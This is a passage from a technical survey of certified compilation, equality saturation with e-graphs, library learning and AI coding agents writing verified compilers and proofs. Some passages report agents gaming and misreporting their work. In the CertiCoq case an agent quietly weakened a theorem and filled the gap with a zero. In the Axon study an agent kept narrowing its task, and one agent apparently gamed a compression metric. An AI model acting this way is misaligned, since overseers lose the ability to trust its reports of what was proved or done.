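10: x = a + 1           10: x = a + 1
20: y = x + 2           20: y = a + 3
21: foo(y)              21: foo(y)
```

The change may make x unnecessary, so that a later pass can delete line 10. The certificate contains two things, a note that x = a + 1 holds in the old program from line 10 to line 20, and an instruction to apply this rule at line 20:

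from x = a + c and y = x + d, conclude y = a + (c + d).

The checker goes through both programs line by line and keeps a list, initially empty, of the variables that may differ between them. At line 10 the instructions are identical, so the list stays empty, and the checker confirms the note about x. At line 20 the instructions differ, so the checker adds y to the list. It then applies the rule and finds that y = a + 3 in the old program. Since y is also a + 3 in the new program and a isn't on the list, the checker removes y. At line 21 both programs pass the same value to foo, and the check succeeds.

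The optimizer has to look up the definition of x anyway to make this change. In Kang and colleagues' outline of the algorithm, writing the certificate takes only three extra lines. For two of LLVM's major optimizations, they added 213 and 440 lines of C++ and left the existing code almost untouched. A CompCert-style proof would have required rewriting the optimizers in Rocq's language.

They checked the two optimizations on 5.3 million lines of C and found four bugs that had gone unnoticed for seven or eight years, despite heavy testing of LLVM with Csmith and other tools. One bug involved a loop that reads a memory cell, passes the value to a function and then stores 42 in the cell. On the first pass the cell is uninitialized, so the function may receive any value. On later passes it should receive 42, but the optimized code passed an undefined value every time. The function in the benchmark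 program that exposed the bug ignored its input, so a test of the program's results would have missed the error. The checker rejected the change because the optimizer's reason for it was false.

Kang and colleagues also proved their checker correct in Rocq. One of the checker's rules had copied LLVM's assumption that computing a constant never causes undefined behavior. The proof of that rule failed because LLVM accepts constants such as 1 / (G − G), where G is an address. The failed proof exposed a mistake in the checker and one of the four bugs in LLVM.

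### A compiler that an agent wrote

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that combines the two approaches. The coding agent Claude Code wrote all of Axon in Lean in 34 days, including the proofs, with Rinard as its only supervisor. Axon compiles a small language modeled on Fortran, with numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, loops and conditionals but no user-defined functions. It produces 64-bit ARM assembly.

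Axon's basic translation from source to assembly has a proof that covers every program, but its optimizations do not. Each optimization produces a certificate along with the new code, and a verified checker tests the certificate. If the check fails, Axon drops the optimization and keeps the previous code.

Axon comes with three kinds of theorem:

- **Refinement.** Whatever the assembly program does, the source program could have done.
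- **Characterization.** The assembly program can only finish, stop with one of two errors (division by zero or an array index out of bounds), or run forever.
- **Totality.** The compiler produces an assembly program for every well-formed source program.

Totality rules out a compiler that rejects every program. Rinard gives it as one reason for proving the basic translation directly. If that step relied on certificates, a rejected certificate would leave the user with no program, whereas a missed optimization only leaves the program slower.

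Certificates made even a faulty optimization safe to run. The agent wrote an optimization that moves assignments out of loops, wrongly assuming that a variable assigned a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout. When a loop assigned the variable several constants, the checker rejected the certificate. Most loops don't do this, so the optimization was still useful. Later, the agent suggested a different way to choose registers and wrote it within minutes. It made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast, and Rinard could use it immediately without reading the code because the checker had not changed.

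Of Axon's 38,000 lines, 31,000 are theorems and their proofs. The certificate checker has about 1,000 lines of code and over 4,500 lines of proof, while the optimizations it checks have roughly 1,350 lines. The trusted parts include a 200-line definition of the source language, a 500-line definition of the assembly language, a parser and the code that prints the assembly program as text. The agent wrote these too, and Rinard only skimmed them.

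The assembly definition is inaccurate in at least one place. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding once at the end, but Axon's definition rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. One of the optimizations introduces this instruction, so a program with a valid certificate can give a slightly different result on a real processor than the one proved. Testing also showed that the agent's compiler was using a register that macOS reserves. The proof could easily have missed this because the formal definition covers the processor but not the operating system's conventions.

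On 24 small numerical benchmarks, Axon's optimized programs took about 2.2 times as long to run as those from a standard Fortran compiler with its usual optimizations. Axon also took much longer to compile programs, up to 103 seconds for a benchmark that the Fortran compiler compiled in 0.14 seconds. Checking the certificates took 90% or more of the optimization time for the simpler optimizations, but less than 2% for register allocation, the most complex one.

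### What a full proof costs

*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) then measured the difference in effort. Starting from Axon, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three optimizations twice, first with certificates and then with a full proof. The table gives the time the agent spent thinking or interacting with Rinard.

| Optimization | With certificates | With full proof | Ratio | Lines of proof added for the full proof |
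|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 19.9 | 4,348 |
| The same, and remove assignments nobody reads | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7.6 | 8,158 |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 8.3 | 6,131 |

The certificate versions needed no new proofs, but the checker had to be changed because it was slow and rejected some correct certificates, for example when an instruction jumped to itself. The agent spent almost four hours on the checker and its proof, more than on the three optimizations together. If this time is included, full proofs took only 3.5 to 4.3 times as long as the certificate versions.

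The fully proved optimizations also ran more slowly than the unproved ones, even excluding the time to check certificates. The agent chose simple methods that were easy to reason about, such as lists instead of hash tables and analyses that repeatedly scanned the whole program. When Rinard had it replace one of these analyses with a standard faster method, the analysis ran 35 to 393 times faster, but the proof needed another round of work. The agent also kept trying to narrow the task. In one early version it replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of removing them, and in another it handled only three of nine kinds of assignment.

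Which version is faster depends on the size of the program. On the dot-product benchmark, the proved version took 1.2 milliseconds to replace variables with constants. The certificate version took 3.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the check. On the largest benchmark, the proved version took 4.1 seconds and the certificate version took 0.43 seconds.

Rinard ran this comparison alone, with one small language and one model, and built each version only once. Rinard also invented credible compilation, which the results favor. The proved versions came second, so the agent could build on working optimizations, which may have made full proofs look easier than they are. On the other hand, even the lower ratios leave out the work of building the checker, which Axon already had. A team that wanted only these three optimizations would have to build it first, and direct proofs might then be the better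 choice.

Rinard expects the gap to grow for complicated optimizations and to persist as models improve, because certificates avoid most of the proof work. But Rinard also reports having since completed fully verified versions of two more advanced optimizations with the agent. Those projects went more smoothly because they began with a clear goal and a detailed plan. Rinard suggests using certificates while an optimization is still changing and proving it correct once it is stable.

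### Adapting an existing proof

An agent can also write proofs for an established compiler. The 7,800-line proof mentioned earlier, which took an agent about 96 hours, belongs to CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, describes how Claude Code wrote it with Opus 4.6. The pass in question gives every intermediate result a name. For example, f(g(x)) becomes

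let a = g(x) in f(a).

Human experts had already written a 5,294-line proof for a related pass. Paraskevopoulou had tried to prove this pass by hand but gave up for lack of time. The agent first tried to finish her abandoned proof and got stuck repeating similar failed attempts. It then started again using the experts' proof as a model, often working unattended for hours. Paraskevopoulou guided it in plain English and fixed two steps by hand. Nobody recorded the human hours, so the comparison with the months the experts needed is rough. The experts also had to invent the method that the agent adapted.

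The theorem covers only programs that stop, so it establishes a kind of partial equivalence. The experts' method for programs that never stop gives each program a limited number of steps and shows that if the old one runs out of steps, so does the new one. This requires the new program to take at least as many steps as the old. But the naming pass can reduce the number of steps. By the compiler's count, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the pass and two after.

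The agent eventually found this counterexample and explained it in a comment. Before that, it had removed the requirement about steps from the theorem without saying so and filled the gap with a zero. Rocq accepted the weaker theorem, and the change was discovered only when the final theorem needed the missing part. The agent's first version of the main theorem was also too weak to use for larger programs, and Paraskevopoulou had to point this out.

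Such mistakes are easier to catch in a verified compiler than in a stream of separate edits. A compiler pass has one main theorem, which a person can read carefully once, and the theorems for the neighboring passes have to fit it. When an agent makes a thousand different edits, each may have its own theorem, which can be wrong in its own way. Tools that generate the theorem mechanically from the old and new code, such as Trivet, avoid much of this risk.

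## Checking refactorings with equality saturation

In credible compilation, the optimizer records a reason for each change it makes. A coding agent that simplifies a formula usually delivers only the old and new code, so a checker needs another way to find the reasons, such as *equality saturation*. People write rules such as x × 1 = x, and a program applies them to both versions in every possible way until it shows that the versions are equal or has to stop. If it succeeds, it can list the rule uses that connect the two versions as the certificate.

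### E-graphs

Applying rewrite rules one at a time can block later simplifications. For example, a sensible rule might replace the multiplication in (a × 2) / 2 with a left shift, a fast instruction that moves a number's binary digits one place. The result, (a << 1) / 2, no longer contains the pair of 2s that would have cancelled, so the program can't simplify it to a. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that avoids this by keeping the old expressions alongside the new ones.

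The egg library stores expressions in an *e-graph*, which groups them into *e-classes* so that all the expressions in a class are equal. Each class contains nodes, and a node is a number, a variable or an operation whose inputs are classes rather than particular expressions. This saves a lot of space. For example, if one class holds three ways to write x and another holds four ways to write y, a single node that adds the two classes represents twelve expressions.

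The program repeats four steps:

1. **Match.** Find every place where the left side of a rule fits something in the e-graph.
2. **Add.** Put the right side of the rule into the e-graph, reusing nodes that are already there.
3. **Merge.** Join the class of the right side with the class that matched, since the rule says they are equal.
4. **Restore congruence.** If two nodes now apply the same operation to the same classes, merge their classes too, and repeat until no such pair is left.

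The e-graph is *saturated* when a round changes nothing. Theorem provers, which used e-graphs long before compilers did, traditionally restored congruence after every merge. egg restores it only at the end of each round, which Willsey and colleagues found much faster.

### A proof in three rounds

Here is how the loop proves that (a × 2) / 2 equals a. Assume for now that the numbers are fractions, so that division never rounds, and that nothing is divided by 0. There are four rules, applied from left to right:

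- doubling: x × 2 = x + x
- regrouping: (x × y) / z = x × (y / z)
- self-division: x / x = 1
- times one: x × 1 = x

In the table, capital letters stand for classes. Class D starts with the old expression, and class A with the new one.

| After | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | 2 | A × B | C / B | |
| Round 1 | a | 2 | A × B, A + A | C / B, A × E | B / B |
| Round 2 | a | 2 | A × B, A + A | C / B, A × E | B / B, 1 |
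| Round 3 | a, C / B, A × E | 2 | A × B, A + A | (merged into A) | B / B, 1 |

In round 1, doubling matches C and adds A + A to it. Regrouping matches D, with A for x and B for both y and z. Its right side needs a class for 2 / 2, so the program creates E and puts A × E into D. In round 2, self-division matches E, because both inputs of B / B are the same class, and adds 1 to E. In round 3, times one matches A × E, because E now contains 1. The right side of that rule is A, so the program merges D into A. A fourth round adds nothing, so the e-graph is saturated.

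The old and new expressions are now in the same class, which proves them equal if the rules are true. Class A also contains the node A × E, which has A as an input, so this small e-graph represents a, a × 1, a × 1 × 1 and so on without end.

Congruence was not needed here, but it would be if the old code computed √((a × 2) / 2) and the new code computed √a. The e-graph would then start with √D and √A in separate classes. Once D merges into A, both nodes become √A, and the fourth step merges their classes. Congruence thus carries an equality deep inside a program up to its final result.

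To compare any two versions, the checker puts both into one e-graph, runs the rules, and checks whether they end up in the same class. Willsey and colleagues used this test on a set of proposed equations between deep-learning operations, and egg took 1.56 seconds while the SMT solver z3 took 24.65. z3 can reason about far more than equations, but this task required only reasoning about equations.

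### Turning a merge into a certificate

If egg only reports that two terms are in the same class, the user has to trust egg. Flatt, Coward and colleagues (2022), in *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure*, removed that need by making egg the first equality saturation engine to produce proofs.

Whenever egg merges two classes, it records a link between two expressions and the reason for it. The links within a class form a tree, so exactly one path connects any two expressions. In the example, the path from the old expression to the new one is:

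1. (a × 2) / 2 = a × (2 / 2), by regrouping
2. a × (2 / 2) = a × 1, by congruence, because 2 / 2 = 1 by self-division
3. a × 1 = a, by times one

Doubling doesn't appear in the list because it isn't needed for the proof. The checker uses only the rules and this list, and doesn't build an e-graph. At each step it matches the named rule against the stated part of the expression, makes the replacement and compares the result with the next line.

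The lists can get long because a tree keeps only the links it needs. If egg finds that a = b, then that b = c, and later that a = c, it discards the last fact, so a proof that a = c takes two steps instead of one. Finding the shortest proof is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact search on large problems. Flatt and colleagues keep the extra links and use a fast approximate search. On 3,571 test problems, their proofs were on average 72.8% as long as z3's.

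Proof length matters a lot when each step is slow to check. Researchers at Intel use egg to optimize circuit designs and a commercial tool to check the results. The tool can fail when two circuits differ too much, so they turn each step of the proof into a pair of circuits and have the tool prove each pair equivalent. For one design, the optimization took less than a minute and the checking took 4.7 hours. A shorter proof cut the checking to 2.3 hours.

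A proof assistant can also do the checking. *Bridging Syntax and Semantics of Lean Expressions in E-Graphs* (2024) describes a Lean tactic that passes an equation and a list of theorems to egg. egg searches for a chain of rewrites, the tactic turns it into a Lean proof, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. A thesis by Rossel extends the tactic to conditional rules and to rewriting inside function definitions. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that worked out which simple algebraic laws imply which others, used the tactic along with a separate prover built on egg.

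### Whether the rules are true

A chain of correctly applied rules proves nothing if one of the rules is false. Regrouping (a × b) / c as a × (b / c) is valid for fractions, but most programs divide integers, and integer division discards the remainder, so (3 × 1) / 2 is 1 while 3 × (1 / 2) is 0.

Such a rule can also make unrelated expressions equal. Suppose a program contains (3 × 1) / 2 and the tool also evaluates constants. Regrouping then puts 1 and 0 in the same class. By congruence, x × 1 and x × 0 are equal for any x. If the rules also include x × 0 = 0 and the tool can use each rule in both directions, every number x equals x × 1, hence x × 0, hence 0. All the numbers in the program then end up in one class, and the tool would certify any change to them.

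Adding a condition fixes the rule. For integers, regrouping is correct if z isn't 0 and divides y exactly, because y then equals z × k for some integer k, and both sides equal x × k. In the example y and z are both 2, so the proof still works for whole numbers, though on a real machine the rule must also exclude overflow. To apply such rules, a tool needs facts about the values in a class, such as that they are never 0. egg lets developers attach these facts to each class and updates them as classes merge.

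Developers can omit the conditions. The egg tutorial includes a rule named "unsafe-invert-division", which replaces a / b with 1 / (b / a). The rule is invalid when a is 0, but egg applies it like any other rule.

The safest way to establish a rule is to prove it as a theorem. The rules used by Lean's egg tactic are Lean theorems. An SMT solver can also prove rules about numbers and bits. For regrouping on integers, it could instead return the counterexample x = 3, y = 1 and z = 2. When neither method is possible, developers fall back on testing.

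*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a tool that relies on both solving and testing. It compares two implementations of the same language model, one from the Transformers library and one from vLLM, which is built for speed. The two libraries use different operations, and there is no ready list of rules connecting them. EMERGE therefore runs both versions on the same input, looks for intermediate results that match, and proposes a rule to explain each match. For example, one rule treats cutting a table of numbers into pieces of width 512 as the same as cutting it into three equal pieces, if the table is 3 × 512 wide.

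EMERGE generated 86 rules across five models, counting repeats, and z3 proved 64 of them. The other 22 mostly involve operations such as attention, which vLLM computes in one specialized routine that z3 can't analyze, so EMERGE only tested them on random inputs. It labels each rule as proved or tested. Any certificate of this kind should do the same, because a chain of rules is only as reliable as its weakest rule. EMERGE found eight previously unknown problems, which developers confirmed. It missed three of 13 known bugs, two of them because the faulty branch never ran on the chosen input.

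### HEC: making rules for loops

The examples so far have been formulas. *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to programs with loops, written in MLIR, a compiler language from the LLVM project. HEC first turns both versions of the program into graphs that record which operation uses which result. This step alone is enough to check some refactorings. If the only change is moving a constant into or out of a loop, both versions produce the same graph.

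HEC has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic, such as the one that turns "not (a and b)" into "(not a) or (not b)". Fixed rules don't work for loops, because the right side would depend on the program. If a compiler unrolls a loop, for example, the new body may contain 2 copies of the old one or 64. HEC therefore writes loop rules while it runs. Suppose the old loop counts from 0 to 101 in steps of 1, and the new code has one loop from 0 to 100 in steps of 2, with two copies of the body, followed by a loop from 100 to 101. HEC recognizes the pattern and has z3 check that the passes add up:

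101 = 50 × 2 + 1.

HEC then adds a rule that equates this particular loop with this particular pair of loops. If the compiler unrolled the code twice and left four loops, HEC first joins them into two and then into one.

Yin and colleagues tested HEC on 12 standard numerical programs, such as matrix multiplication, that MLIR's own optimizer, mlir-opt, had transformed. HEC proved every reported transformation correct for ten of them. Most checks took well under a minute, but checking loops unrolled by 16 and then by 8 took from 32 seconds to more than six minutes, because the code and the e-graph both grow quickly. In a separate set of generated programs with changes only to arithmetic and logic, the largest program, at 108,012 lines, took 38 minutes to check.

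The other two programs exposed an error in how mlir-opt unrolls loops. In a simplified version, a loop runs from n + 10 up to 2n. If n is 5, the range is 15 up to 10, so the original loop doesn't run, but the unrolled code runs its body once. Another test exposed an error in loop fusion, which combines two loops into one. The first loop copies each element of an array from the one before it, and the second adds 1 to each copy. If the first element is 5, the original code produces 5, 6, 6, 6 and so on. The fused loop copies elements that it has already increased, so it produces 5, 6, 7, 8 and so on.

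Yin and colleagues write that HEC never declares two different programs equal, but this depends on the fixed rules, the loop patterns, egg and the program that turns MLIR into graphs all being correct. They assume that the loop patterns are correct, and z3 checks only whether a program meets a pattern's conditions. They justify the fixed rules as textbook identities, but not every textbook identity holds on a machine. One of their rules is (a << b) << c = a << (b + c). With 8-bit numbers, shifting by 4 twice gives 0, but MLIR doesn't define the result of a single shift by 8. HEC's rules do depend on the number of bits, so this one may carry a condition that excludes the case. Replaying egg's proof in a small checker would remove the need to trust egg, but not the other parts.

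### Model code spread over many processors

Large language models run on many processors at once, and the code that divides up the work is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model must compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. One processor computes 3, another computes 8, and a step called all-reduce adds the parts. If a developer forgets the all-reduce, one processor carries on with 3 and the other with 8. The model then gives worse answers without crashing.

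*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool for catching such errors. It compares the distributed program with a simpler, single-processor reference version. Merging equivalence classes isn't enough, because the pieces on separate processors aren't equal to the whole. Scalify therefore also records relations, such as "these parts add up to that result", and has rules for how each operation changes them. A missing all-reduce shows up as an addition that mixes a complete result with a partial one.

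Scalify ran out of resources when it used a single e-graph for a whole model, even one with only 8 billion parameters. It therefore splits the model at the boundaries between layers and reuses its results when a layer has the same structure as an earlier one. With this method, it checked the code that runs the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 32 processor cores. The check took 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer. The time doesn't depend on how many numbers each table holds, because the rules treat a table as a single object.

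Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues recreated. The other two arose outside the code it examines. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software for running models. When a check fails, Scalify points to the first operations whose inputs it could match but whose results it couldn't, which usually leads developers to the faulty line or function.

### When the classes stay separate

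Two versions that never end up in the same class may still be equal. In the worked example, without the self-division rule, the e-graph saturates after one useful round with (a × 2) / 2 and a in separate classes. Saturation shows only that these rules can't prove the two expressions equal.

When HEC can't create any more rules, it reports that the programs are not equivalent, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it can give this answer for equivalent programs. The result should be "unknown". The two errors in mlir-opt are certain because each comes with an input on which the old and new code behave differently.

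Many runs never saturate. The rule x × y = (x + 1) × y − y is true, but each use creates a new product, (x + 1) × y, to which the rule applies again. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) notes that tools often stop at a time limit. Stopping early can't produce a false proof, since every merge made so far is still justified, but it can keep the tool from finding a valid one. *Optimizing Tensor Computation Graphs with Equality Saturation and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) shows this with (a × 2) / 2. When the number of nodes is limited, applying the rules in a good order reaches a in time, while a bad order fills the e-graph first. E-graphs were supposed to make rule order irrelevant, but it matters again whenever space runs out.

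### Long sums, side effects and loops

The rules x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) are among the most ordinary, and they fill an e-graph fastest. Together they allow any grouping of a sum's terms, so the e-graph gets a class for every nonempty subset of the terms. A sum of n different variables produces 2ⁿ − 1 classes and 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 additions, which is about 57,000 additions for 10 variables and about 3.5 billion for 20.

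One solution is to drop these two rules and store the whole sum as a single node whose inputs form an unordered collection. *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026) takes this approach and also handles variables whose names don't matter, such as loop counters. Matching is harder with this representation, because applying a rule like x + (−x) = 0 requires finding a term and its negation anywhere in the collection. *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation* (2026) gives a search procedure for this pattern.

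Side effects cause a different problem. If a program reads one line from a file and then another, a simple e-graph represents both calls as the same node, read(), so they share a class and the tool wrongly concludes that the two lines are always the same. The usual remedy is to give each call the current state of the outside world as an input and have it return a new state along with its result. The calls become read(s₀) and read(s₁), which are different nodes.

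This makes it harder to take a program back out of the e-graph, as an optimizer must. Congruence can produce expressions in which two operations start from the same state, which no ordinary program can do. Flatt, Pal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Extraction for Effectful E-graphs* that finding even one runnable program in such an e-graph is NP-complete in general. Their algorithm works well on typical code, where it was 520 times faster than the earlier method. A tool that only compares two existing programs avoids this difficulty because both are already runnable.

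Loops remain the main limit, because a certificate from an e-graph is a finite chain of replacements. Such a chain is enough for edit A, which moves the loop of `average` into a helper called `add_up`. Applying the definition of `add_up` once as a rule replaces the call with the loop, and the two versions then match.

If the helper is recursive, the chain never ends, because replacing a call with its definition leaves another call on a shorter list, and the list can have any length. Proving that the recursive sum equals the loop takes induction, which the four steps don't include. But someone can prove it once in Lean and add the theorem as a rule for every later refactoring that swaps one form for the other.

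## Certifying changes to a shared library

Edit A gives a single function a helper. Program-search systems do the same for a whole collection of programs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes short programs to fit examples, such as a few lists of numbers and the same lists sorted. After each round of solving tasks, it turns code that recurs in its solutions into named library functions and rewrites the solutions to call them. The library makes later programs shorter and therefore easier to find. The system found a sorting program with five function calls in under ten minutes. Without the library, the same program takes 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

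### Two programs that share x + x

Here are two programs:

f(x) = (x + x) × 3
g(x) = 10 − ((x + 1) + (x + 1))

Both add something to itself, so the library gains the function double(z) = z + z, and the programs become

f(x) = double(x) × 3
g(x) = 10 − double(x + 1).

The checker tests the rewrite by *unfolding* the definition of `double`, which means replacing each call with the function's body and putting the argument in place of z. double(x) becomes x + x, and double(x + 1) becomes (x + 1) + (x + 1). Both programs now match the originals symbol for symbol, so the checker accepts the change. If the rewriter had written double(x) in g by mistake, unfolding would give 10 − (x + x), and the comparison would fail.

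In a *pure* language, evaluating an expression produces a value and does nothing else. A call therefore has the same value as its unfolded body, so if the unfolded new program matches the original, the two are equivalent on every input, and neither has to be run. The rewriter doesn't have to write a proof, because the checker can do the unfolding itself from the library and the new programs.

The checker must not confuse different variables that share a name. Suppose add(k) stands for the function that takes x to x + k, and a program with its own variable x calls add(x). Replacing k with x gives the function that takes x to x + x, which is wrong because the two x's are different variables. Stitch, the tool presented in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022), avoids this by replacing variable names with numbers. Each number counts outward from a variable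 to the function that introduced it, and Stitch adjusts the numbers whenever it moves an expression.

### How the systems find patterns

A new function is worth adding if it reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. If every number, variable, operation and call counts as one unit, the original f and g have 5 and 9 units. The new versions have 4 and 6, and the body of `double` has 3, so the total falls from 14 to 13. If g had been 10 − (x + x), the total would have risen from 10 to 11, and the system would have left both programs unchanged.

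DreamCoder searches for patterns by rewriting its solutions in many equivalent ways. In one experiment, it had a program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted 1 from every number. From these it discovered `map`, a function that applies any other function to each element of a list. Neither program contained `map`, so DreamCoder had to consider about 10¹⁴ refactorings, which it stored in a compact structure with a million nodes. It limits the search to refactorings within three evaluation steps of the original program, where one step replaces one call with the function's body. The limit also shortens the check that a refactoring is equivalent to the original.

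Stitch builds the shared function directly. Bowers and colleagues give an example with three programs that contain these expressions:

3 + (2 + 4) × 2
3 + 4 × (3 + x)
3 + x × (2 + 1)

Stitch starts with a blank and fills it in piece by piece. The pattern "3 + ?" fits all three expressions, and so does the more detailed 3 + a × b, which becomes the library function. Adding detail to a pattern never makes it fit in more places, so Stitch can calculate the most that any more detailed version could save, and drop the pattern if it has already found something better. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, and its libraries were about as good.

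### What equations add

babble, which Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *BABBLE*, introduced, compares pairs of expressions, keeps what they share and replaces the rest with variables. From 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 it gets x + 1. A method that only compares symbols finds nothing useful in 2 + 1 and 1 + 3, though a person would see the same pattern. babble therefore also takes a list of equations, such as x + y = y + x. It puts the programs into an e-graph, which holds every version of them that the equations allow, and looks for patterns there. It can then define inc(x) = x + 1 and rewrite the two programs as inc(2) and inc(3).

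Unfolding inc(3) gives 3 + 1, but the original was 1 + 3, so the certificate needs another step that uses the equation x + y = y + x to swap the two numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that, without equations, unfolding always gives back the original program, and that it always finishes because their formal language has no recursion. With equations, unfolding gives only a program that the equations make equal to the original, so the equations, which experts have to supply, become part of the trusted base. If someone applied x + y = y + x to Python, where + also joins strings, a checker that trusted the equation would accept a rewrite that turns "ab" into "ba".

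In return, the equations make the library more useful. In one example, three drawing programs contain plain hexagons and scaled polygons. The equation "a figure scaled by 1 is the same figure" lets a single function draw both kinds. The code shrinks from 196 units to 72 with the equation, and to 81 without it. On four sets of 250 drawing programs, the equations made the compressed code a further 11% to 26% smaller.

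### What goes wrong in ordinary languages

In a language such as Python, a check based on unfolding can accept a rewrite that changes behavior. Suppose a rewriter changes `input() + input()`, which reads two lines and joins them, to `double(input())`, which reads one line and repeats it. Unfolding `double` gives back `input() + input()`, which matches the original, so the check accepts the change.

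Errors cause the same problem. Edit B makes `average` return 0 for an empty list:

```
return 0 if len(xs) == 0 else total / len(xs)
```

If several functions contain a line like this, a rewriter might move the choice into a helper:

```
def or_zero(empty, value):
    return 0 if empty else value

return or_zero(len(xs) == 0, total / len(xs))
```

Unfolding gives back the original line, but Python evaluates a function's arguments before calling it, so the new code divides by zero on an empty list. A cautious checker could accept a match only when each argument is a constant or a local variable, because evaluating those can't read input or raise an error. The rewriter can often meet this requirement by assigning an argument to a local variable before the call, as long as the old code always computed it exactly once at that point.

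Errors caused by shared state are harder to spot. Suppose two programs each keep a counter that starts at 0, and a rewriter moves the counter into the library. Each program still behaves correctly when it runs alone. But if both run in the same process, the second starts counting where the first stopped, and a checker that unfolds each program separately won't detect the error.

A recursive library function can require the induction described in the last section, but it doesn't always. DreamCoder's language has a built-in recursion operator, and both programs that led to `map` used it the same way. Unfolding `map` leaves the operator in place, so the result can match the original program directly.

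When a library function changes after programs start to use it, nobody has to check its callers in a pure language if the new version has the same signature and returns the same result for every input. If the new version reorders the function's parameters, every call has to change too. The checker can expose any call that the rewriter missed by unfolding the old calls with the old definition and the new calls with the new one. It can't check programs it never sees, such as another company's code that uses the library.

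### Merging programs with tests as the judge

Most code is written in ordinary languages, where the usual standard is still passing tests. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Librarian, a system that uses a language model to merge separate Python programs into a shared library. Librarian groups similar programs, asks the model for several joint rewrites of each group and discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original. From the rest, it picks the one with the best compression score, which measures how easily a small language model can predict the code. If no rewrite qualifies, it keeps the original.

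They tested it on MiniCode, a benchmark they built from solutions to programming contests and software written by language models. On ten sets of 30 contest solutions, the rewritten code, including the library, had 0.53 times the compression score of the original and 0.66 times as many tokens. The libraries had about ten functions each, but the programs used 38% of them only once. The rewritten programs passed 90.67% of the tests, 6.33 percentage points more than the originals.

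The higher pass rate means that Librarian changed the programs' behavior. Some original solutions were wrong, and the rewrites fixed some of their errors. A checker that required full equivalence would have rejected those rewrites. Librarian's rule compares only the share of tests passed, so a rewrite that fixes two cases and breaks one qualifies. The contest programs had about ten tests each, and Dristi and Dwyer found that about a fifth of faulty rewrites pass the existing tests.

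The compression score is also flawed, because it can improve when the code gets longer. Kovačič and colleagues also gave eight sets of contest solutions to coding agents. In all eight, the agent using OpenAI's codex-mini produced code with the same pass rate and number of branches as the original, but about 230 tokens longer. The agent had probably added a library file and left the programs unchanged, yet its score improved by 13%. The token count is therefore the safer measure of what Librarian achieved.

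Agents did worse on larger programs. In each of ten tasks, an agent had to merge two projects that averaged 6,400 lines. Claude Sonnet 4 made the code longer in all ten, and in four the merged code failed tests that the original had passed. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty is that the agent had to design the library as well as preserve behavior.

Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues study library design separately in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026). An agent writes a library from a list of required capabilities, and three weaker agents then use it to solve programming problems. The benchmark has 15 libraries and 242 problems in four languages. A solution's score combines the share of tests it passes with how short and simple it is compared with an expert's solution.

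| Library | Score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% |
| Established library written by people | 46.6 | 85.4% |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% |

The libraries mostly affected how much code the agents wrote and hardly affected whether programs were correct. In a sample of solutions that were too long and failed some tests, Orlanski and colleagues blamed 64% of the excess code on library functions that were too rigid or took too much code to use, and only 14% on missing functions. This matters for certification because agents that avoid a library write their own copies of its functions, and someone later has to merge those copies.

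Their benchmark can't use equivalence as its standard, because a new library has no old version to compare with. Certifying a new library would require a specification.

### RefactorProof: certified refactorings and broken proofs

Refactorings of Lean programs can have real certificates because the programs are pure functions. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* introduced the RefactorProof benchmark in October 2026. It measures how easily such certificates can be found and tests whether an existing proof of correctness still works after the code changes.

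It starts from 185 small Lean programs, each with a specification. A script applies five kinds of refactoring to them, without using a language model. Lean then tries to certify each new version with the fixed series of proof methods described earlier. This produced 458 certified variants.

| Refactoring | Attempted | Certified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 181 | 180 | 99.4% |
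| Move the whole body into a helper | 179 | 178 | 99.4% |
| Swap the operands of an operation such as + or "and" | 122 | 50 | 41.0% |
| Reverse a condition and exchange its two branches | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Move the "else" branch into a helper | 18 | 18 | 100% |

Library learning makes the two kinds of change that create a helper, and Lean certified 196 of 197 attempts. Unfolding definitions was enough in every certified case.

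Swapping operands looks just as harmless, and the 72 rejected swaps may well be correct. Of these, 71 were in recursive functions. When a + b becomes b + a inside a recursive function, the recursive calls differ too, so the proof usually needs induction, which the fixed methods don't attempt.

A certified variant isn't always usable. Lean's compiler failed to produce runnable code for two of the 458 variants, although the proofs that they equal the originals are valid.

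The benchmark then takes a proof that the original program meets its specification and checks it, unchanged, against the new version. People had written proofs for 46 of the programs. Three language models trained to write proofs, with at most 32 billion parameters, had each written proofs for between 26 and 31. The next table gives the average share of refactorings after which these proofs still passed the check.

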